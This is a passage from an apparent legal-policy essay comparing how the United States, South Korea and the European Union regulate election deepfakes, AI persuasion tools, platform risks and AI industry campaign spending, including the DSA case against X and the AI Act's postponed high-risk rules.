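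American doctrine offers a principled answer to self-entrenchment. If no official may punish a false political statement merely for being false, no majority can define falsehood to suit itself. This goes further than Ely's idea of the judge as a referee and is close to Kelsen's position. The protection worked quickly in California, where Mendez suspended almost all of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, fifteen days after Newsom signed it and a month before the election.

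South Korea's courts do judge whether campaign statements are true, and the case of the opposition leader Lee Jae-myung shows the risk. In November 2024 a court convicted him of making false statements in the 2022 presidential campaign. The sentence would have barred him from the next presidential election if it had become final. An appeal court acquitted him in March 2025, but the Supreme Court overturned the acquittal on 1 May, a month before an election that he was the favourite to win. Judges could therefore have removed the leading candidate over disputed remarks. His party's members on a parliamentary committee then voted to narrow the offence he was charged with. Lee won, and the judges suspended the case because he was president. Article 82-8 is safer in this respect, since its 90-day ban doesn't require anyone to judge what is true.

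The American approach also paralyses legislators, who have spent years drafting laws that they can't use against the best-funded campaigns, and other states may hesitate to try. Strict scrutiny resembles a decision model in which *A*, the harm of a wrongful restriction, is so large that hardly any probability of a threat can justify acting. That makes sense for a ban on political speech but less sense for a short label on a video that viewers would otherwise take for real, and Mendez applied the same test to both. His reasoning would put even Israel's narrow labelling duty in doubt. Yet Kohls put a parody label on his own video without spoiling the joke, which suggests that the real problem was the size of California's disclaimer.

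American authorities did act against the New Hampshire robocalls, using rules that don't require deciding whether political speech is true. Within three weeks, the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that a 1991 law on automated calls also covered AI-generated voices. It later fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million, mainly because he had disguised the number they came from. In 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression, a charge that depended on what the calls said. The content-neutral rules used against him don't help against a forged video on a candidate's own website.

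### Federal limits on state AI laws

State laws also face opposition in Washington, where many politicians want one national policy on AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Critics warned that the bill would block election deepfake laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening states with the loss of some federal money. It also called for a draft federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for areas such as child safety. The order did not list elections among the exceptions. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. So far Section 230, passed in 1996,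 has done more damage to an election deepfake law than any other federal statute.

Overriding state laws would be easier to defend if Congress had rules of its own. In 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill against deceptive AI content about federal candidates, but the full Senate never voted on it. That September the Federal Election Commission declined to write a rule specific to AI and said only that its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation also applied to AI. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the United States would have no general rule on election deepfakes.

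### AI money in election campaigns

Legislators who want to regulate AI also face an industry that can spend heavily for or against them. The largest group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised $125 million in 2025 and wants a light national framework in place of separate state laws. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York's state assembly.

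Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. On the other side, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These three sums total $210 million, less than a tenth of it for regulation. Most of this money concerns AI model safety and the power of the states, and election deepfakes are a minor issue for the donors. But a federal law that overrode state AI rules might also remove the deepfake laws.

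The midterm results are weak evidence about whether the spending worked. Republicans lost heavily in November 2026, but that was not necessarily a defeat for the industry, because Leading the Future had set up separate committees to support Democrats and Republicans. Groups like this also tend to back candidates who are likely to win, so their success rate overstates their influence. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, about zero effect on whom people chose in general elections. Money probably matters more in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels.

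The cryptocurrency industry tried the same strategy in 2024. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. Brown lost by less than four points while Trump carried the state by eleven, so the national swing alone may explain his loss. Yet in July 2025 Congress passed a digital currency law that the industry had wanted. Members may have voted for it because they agreed with it, or because they had seen what happened to Brown. If Brown's defeat even partly explains their votes, the spending can succeed by influencing legislators directly, without changing many voters' choices.

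This creates a version of the circularity problem that involves no deception. Even if voters have accurate information, a legislature may fail to restrict AI because the industry helped elect some of its members or frightened the rest. The First Amendment makes this hard to prevent, since the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* (2010) that the government may not limit independent election spending by companies. Mendez quoted the same judgment when he rejected AB 2839. The doctrine therefore protects companies that pay for campaigns against their regulators, as well as protecting a satirist from the governor.

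The Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules in *Citizens United* by eight votes to one. Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can give through a nonprofit, and voters then see only the nonprofit's name. Congress could close this gap without judging what any advertisement says, though its members would again be voting on rules for their own campaigns.

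## The European Union: duties on platforms and AI providers

Judges often blocked American states' attempts to ban election deepfakes. The European Union (EU) regulates the companies whose systems carry or generate political messages but leaves most of the messages alone, including many false ones. *The European Constitutional Way to Address Disinformation* (De Gregorio and Pollicino, 2025) places this approach between liberal and illiberal models. The approach combines procedural safeguards for users, rules about risk, and standards that companies and public authorities develop together.

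### The duty to reduce risks to elections

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks of their services, including "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". They must consider how their recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, contribute to these risks, and whether someone could exploit the service with fake or automated accounts. Article 35 requires them to act against the risks they find. In guidelines issued in March 2024, the European Commission suggested that they set up a dedicated team for each election and clearly label AI-generated material.

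The DSA does not make lawful political posts illegal, and a platform that removes or demotes a post must give its author reasons and a way to appeal. But the duty to assess and reduce risks still affects lawful speech. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) discusses an example concerning mental health. In November 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk that its feed draws users into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Each video may comply with TikTok's rules, because the harm comes from repetition.

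In an election, the same reasoning would apply to a feed that shows someone the same candidate twenty times a day. TikTok could respond by spreading such videos out, and the candidate would reach fewer people although nobody had deleted a post. This would also hurt candidates whose videos are popular because people like them. In April 2024 the Commission also opened proceedings against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, partly because it suspected the company of unlawfully demoting political content. Scrutinizing both repetition and demotion makes the duty harder to use against one side, but it leaves companies unsure how much political content to show.

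### From the opening of a case to a fine

The Commission's case against X is the only one so far to end in a fine. Part of it concerned Article 25 of the DSA, which forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. X let anyone buy the blue check mark, which had once meant that the company had confirmed who an account belonged to. In a campaign, such a mark makes it easier to pass as a politician or a news outlet.

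The Commission alone enforces the duties on systemic risk. For other rules, it can take over a case about a very large platform from a national regulator, usually the Irish one, because many technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. It can open proceedings without a complaint from a candidate or permission from a court. It can demand documents, inspect offices and order a company to preserve data. If it suspects a breach, it sends the company preliminary findings, and the company can read the file and reply before any final decision.

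The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission can add daily payments if the breach continues. A company can avoid a fine by offering binding commitments, as TikTok did over its advertising archive. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for its check marks, its poor advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers access to public data.

Investigators could establish all of this by examining X's own procedures, without asking whether a post was true or how anyone had voted, which was the question that Romania's judges could not answer. A case under Articles 34 and 35 is harder to prove, because the Commission has to show that an assessment was careless or that the safeguards were not reasonable, proportionate and effective. Isola's analysis gives an example of such evidence. TikTok rated the remaining risk from its feed "Medium" and cited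 the number of harmful videos it had removed. But its main safeguard is supposed to limit the repetition of permitted videos, so the number of removals is not evidence of whether it works.

X and its owner, Elon Musk, have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. This may take years. In a competition case against Google, the final judgment came in 2024, seven years after the fine.

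| Case | Opened | Latest step | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: check marks, advertising archive, data for researchers | December 2023 | Fine in December 2025, now before the General Court | Almost 2 years |
| TikTok: addictive design | February 2024 | Preliminary findings in February 2026 | Almost 2 years |
| TikTok: rabbit holes | February 2024 | Preliminary findings in November 2026 | 2 years 8 months |
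| TikTok: Romanian election | December 2024 | Still collecting evidence in October 2026 | Almost 22 months |

The last case matters most for elections and has made the least progress. The Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data on 5 December 2024, a day before Romania's court annulled the vote, and opened proceedings on 17 December. According to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) ("The European Commission investigates TikTok over the elections in Romania"), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission had first needed to analyse classified documents from the Romanian authorities, and that other elections could supply further evidence. When he spoke, the winner of Romania's new election had been in office for sixteen months.

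The DSA can still be useful despite the delay, because a company that expects a fine may act before the Commission does. TikTok reported removing six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024. The Commission can also order interim measures in urgent cases. But an ordinary DSA case takes too long to protect the election that prompted it, and can only influence how a platform behaves in later elections.

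### Political advertising disappears from large platforms

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Every paid political message must carry a label that names its sponsor and the election it concerns, with a notice stating how much the sponsor paid and whether the advertisement targets particular groups. Advertisers may target people online only with data that those people supplied and explicitly agreed to share for this purpose, and may not build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. In the last three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 6 percent of their annual turnover.

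These rules do not depend on what an advertisement says, and they address the problem of hidden sponsors that the Romanian campaign exposed. But Google and Meta decided that compliance was too difficult and stopped selling political advertisements in the EU before the rules took full effect. Meta, which called the requirements unworkable, also stopped selling advertisements on social issues, including those from charities.

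The regulation bans hardly any domestic advertising, and its defenders can fairly say that the companies chose to leave. For a new party, however, the result is much the same as a ban. Erika Franklin Fowler and colleagues found in a 2021 study of American campaigns that a much wider range of candidates advertised on Facebook than on television. Established politicians can rely more on news coverage, so losing cheap online advertising probably hurts challengers most, although nobody intended the regulation to entrench incumbents.

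Hidden payments may also become more attractive. TikTok had banned political advertising years before the Romanian election, but influencers on the platform still took money to promote Georgescu. The regulation also covers paid influencers, but enforcing it requires finding the payments.

### The AI Act and its postponement

The AI Act of 2024 treats several kinds of AI system as high-risk, including those intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Tools that only help organise a campaign, such as by planning canvassing routes, do not count, because voters never see what they produce. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test for accuracy, keep logs and technical records, ensure that a person can oversee the system, and register it in a public EU database.

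A chatbot that a party builds to win over undecided voters would clearly be high-risk. A general chatbot that gives slightly slanted answers would not be, because its provider did not intend it to influence votes. The Act partly closes this gap by treating anyone who repurposes a general system for a high-risk use as its provider. A campaign that instructed an ordinary chatbot to argue for its candidate would take on the provider's duties.

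These rules were supposed to apply from August 2026. The EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. One reason was that the European standards bodies, responsible for turning the legal requirements into technical ones, missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standards only in October 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment only delayed the rules and changed little of substance, though Raposo also thinks the Act regulates too much. Companies can reasonably ask how to comply without standards. But France will elect a president and Poland a parliament before the new date, and systems already in use by then will escape most of the duties unless their design changes significantly.

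Until then, the Act's labelling duties matter more. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity has had to disclose it. Evident satire needs only a notice that does not spoil the work, which avoids the defect that the American judge found in California's law. Providers must also mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. For many systems already on the market, the marking duty began on 2 December 2026.

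Voters cannot tell from any of these labels that a chatbot is working for a party. A neutral assistant and a campaign's persuasion tool would carry the same notice, "You are talking to an AI." Developers of the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks, and the code of practice that the Commission approved for them includes harmful manipulation of large populations. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. The duty does not cover a campaign that trains a small, free model to persuade.

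### The European Democracy Shield

The Commission presented the European Democracy Shield in November 2025 as a plan for using these laws together against disinformation and foreign interference. The plan includes a protocol for coordinating responses to major incidents under the DSA, according to TechNadu's *EU Unveils ‘European Democracy Shield’ Strategy to Combat Disinformation with Online Platforms*. Its central body, the European Centre for Democratic Resilience, opened in February 2026 to help governments share expertise. Membership is voluntary, and all 27 states have joined. The Shield consists mainly of non-binding tools, and its practical effect is still unclear, according to *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience* (2026) by TEPSA, a network of European research institutes.

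In June 2026 a special committee of the European Parliament voted by 20 to 9, with two abstentions, for a report on the Shield (Magenta, *Democracy under siege, the EU raises its defences*, 2026). The report called for binding tools, stronger sanctions, and a Centre with its own budget and legal mandate (European Parliament, *Special committee adopts proposals to improve the European Democracy Shield*, 2026). Nathalie Loiseau, the committee's chair, warned against a merely symbolic body (The Brussels Times, *MEPs do not want EU anti-disinformation body to be purely 'symbolic'*). In November the Centre was still recruiting independent organisations for its advisory platform, with a deadline of 17 January 2027 (European Commission, *The Centre opens a call for independent stakeholders*, 2026).

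Binding powers would need careful limits. TEPSA warns that illiberal governments could co-opt the Shield, and every member state has a place in the Centre, including any with a government like Orbán's. If the Centre could label organisations as foreign agents, such a government could use it as Orbán's used Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office.

Some opponents already believe the Shield has far greater powers than it does. EBU Spotlight's *Viral claim European Democratic Shield can void national elections incorrect* examined a claim that the Shield could void national elections. As the claim spread in February 2025, the French far-right politician Florian Philippot described the Shield in a post as a supranational body. Nineteen months later, Euronews' *No, the EU Democracy Shield won't overturn the French election outcome* (2026) refuted a version about the French presidential election.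 Only national authorities can annul a national election, as a Romanian court did in 2024.

### From content to structure

You-Hao Lai, a Taiwanese legal scholar, offers the most complete theory of why a democracy should regulate in this way. After nearly four decades of authoritarian rule, Taiwan's citizens are wary of censorship. They relied on volunteer fact-checkers and media education to counter Chinese propaganda. This approach worked for years, but Lai thinks it can no longer cope with the volume. He also rejects answering propaganda with more speech, because a hostile state can exhaust the public's attention by producing more speech than anyone else.

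Lai argues that a democracy should defend its information environment, the conditions that allow reliable information to reach the public. Since volunteers cannot bind a platform, and a foreign government has immunity from domestic courts, the task falls to the state. He proposes that it regulate three layers:

- the personal data with which campaigns find and target an audience, through privacy law and limits on transfers abroad;
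- the AI systems that produce content, through safety standards and measures against misuse;
- coordinated behaviour on platforms, through duties to detect fake networks and trace the covert foreign money behind them.

Companies controlled by an authoritarian state would have heavier duties at each layer as a condition of market access. Lai keeps narrow rules against incitement and plainly illegal content, and he accepts that even neutral rules need a clear legal basis, judicial review and proportionality.

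The experiments on persuasion support some of these layers better than others. Personal information about the listener barely made the chatbots more persuasive, so data rules would do little to weaken their arguments. Those rules could still make it harder to find receptive people, which the Russian-linked network in Romania reportedly did first. Safety standards for AI would bind the large companies, but a foreign intelligence service can run its own model. The third layer would apply to an operation whichever model it used, so the proposal depends heavily on that layer.

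Meta popularised the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of accounts that work together while misleading people about who is behind them. A thousand volunteers who agree in a chat group to post the same video at eight o'clock are coordinated but authentic. If a party pays half of them and they do not mention it, it is less clear whether they are still authentic. Software can detect that accounts share a device or post identical text, but a person has to decide how much similarity to allow.

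Even a very accurate detector can mistake many supporters for fakes. Suppose that a platform has 10 million accounts in a country, that 25,000 of them are fake, and that its detector catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the genuine accounts. It catches 22,500 fakes:

0.9 × 25,000 = 22,500

But it also flags 99,750 real people:

0.01 × 9,975,000 = 99,750

More than four in five of the flagged accounts are therefore genuine. A platform would need to check them further before acting, and it has little time for that in the last days of a campaign. The mistakes would probably fall more heavily on supporters of a new movement, because they are likely to have new accounts that post often and repeat each other, and such accounts look suspicious.

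Judgements can differ widely, as they did in Romania. According to a February 2026 report by the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee, TikTok told the Commission that it had found no evidence of a network of accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign, although Romania's intelligence papers had described one. TikTok had a motive to deny that it had missed a network, and the intelligence services did not publish their data, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Independent researchers could if they had access to platform data, which is why X's refusal to provide it is serious.

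Lai's focus on foreign states leaves another gap, because domestic parties can also pay for covert campaigns, as a governing party reportedly did in Romania. A duty to detect fake networks should therefore apply no matter who pays for them. Deciding which companies an authoritarian state controls would also be a political judgement about the owner, even if the resulting duties were neutral about content.

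Neutral rules are still harder to use against political rivals than bans on parties or posts. An official who wanted to use Article 34 against a rival would have to bring a case against a company, defend it in court and change the feed for every candidate at once. This slow process makes the DSA poorly suited to emergencies, but it also makes the law harder to abuse. Informal pressure is quicker, and a company that fears a fine may remove lawful posts without waiting for an order.

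### The legitimacy of the Commission

Voters do not elect the Commission directly. National leaders propose its president, the European Parliament elects that person, and each member state puts forward one commissioner. Parliament must approve the whole team and can dismiss it by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. A motion to dismiss it failed in July 2025 by 360 votes to 175.

This distance from voters also protects against the circularity problem. A deception that decided a Romanian election could affect the choice of one of the 27 commissioners, and Romania elects only 33 of the 720 members of the European Parliament. The DSA passed Parliament in July 2022 by 539 votes to 54, months before ChatGPT appeared. The protection is weaker against bias in one popular AI system, because all 27 countries elect the European Parliament within the same few days and many of their voters use the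 same services.

German theory would require the DSA to be detailed enough to make up for the Commission's distance from voters, and it is only partly so. Its rules on advertising archives are precise, but "negative effects on civic discourse" is nearly as open-ended as "Russian influence" in Poland's 2023 law. However, the Commission can apply that standard only to very large companies, not to candidates, and the courts review its decisions.

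MCC Brussels, a think tank linked to a college that Orbán's government funded, argues that the Shield protects an "unelected European Commission" from dissent and accountability. TEPSA sees criticism that denies the EU any role in countering foreign manipulation as a way of legitimising illiberal rule. But MCC's political connections don't refute its argument. The Commission has to work with whoever wins national elections, and Georgescu was hostile to the EU. Regnier says the Commission wants only to ensure that the result reflects the voters' choice, not to decide who should win, but Eurosceptic voters have little reason to trust this assurance.

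In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Digital Services Act (DSA), published a letter to Elon Musk hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X, reminding him of his duties under the Act. The Commission said it had not agreed the timing or wording with Breton, who left office the following month. The letter had no legal force, but it gave critics a good example by linking the power to fine X with an interview with one candidate.

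The US government has escalated the conflict. In December 2025, shortly after the fine against X, it barred Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country. On a visit to Budapest days before Hungary's election in April 2026, Vice President JD Vance called the campaign one of the worst cases of foreign election interference he knew of. Fidesz was making the same accusation against Brussels. In September, the US Department of Justice announced in *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) that the government wanted to support X in the General Court.

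The Department objects that the Commission is trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. It also says the Commission ignored the legal separation between a company and its owner when it held Musk liable and treated his businesses as one economic unit. Regnier said the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). He also said that the Commission had plenty of evidence and that the court was fully independent (AFP, *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine*, 2026).

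The complaint about jurisdiction is weak, because X offers its service to millions of people in the EU, and states routinely regulate foreign products sold on their territory. The complaint about Musk's personal liability raises a serious legal question, but only about who must pay. X can comply with the decision without deleting any lawful posts, so American officials' description of the DSA as censorship fits this case poorly. The censorship charge would be stronger against a future decision on how X handles disinformation, or against a platform's quiet deletion of posts.

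Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the Commission's preliminary findings on addictive design "categorically false" and promised to contest them. A company can challenge such factual findings in court, whereas the Polish commission's targets could have lost their right to hold office before a court heard their case.

Others complain that the Commission is too cautious. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Commission was delaying its decision on X during trade talks with Washington. Regnier said in September 2026 that a DSA case would not affect the wider relationship. But the Commission both negotiates over tariffs and decides whether to fine American platforms, so it can be accused of political motives whether it acts or waits.

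An independent agency, designed as a guarantor institution, could take over enforcing the rules on elections. EU law makes this difficult, because under the *Meroni* judgment of 1958 EU institutions may delegate only clearly defined powers to an outside body. An agency could probably check whether an advertising archive is complete. Deciding when a feed harms civic discourse requires much more discretion, so legislators would have to define that harm more precisely before delegating the decision.
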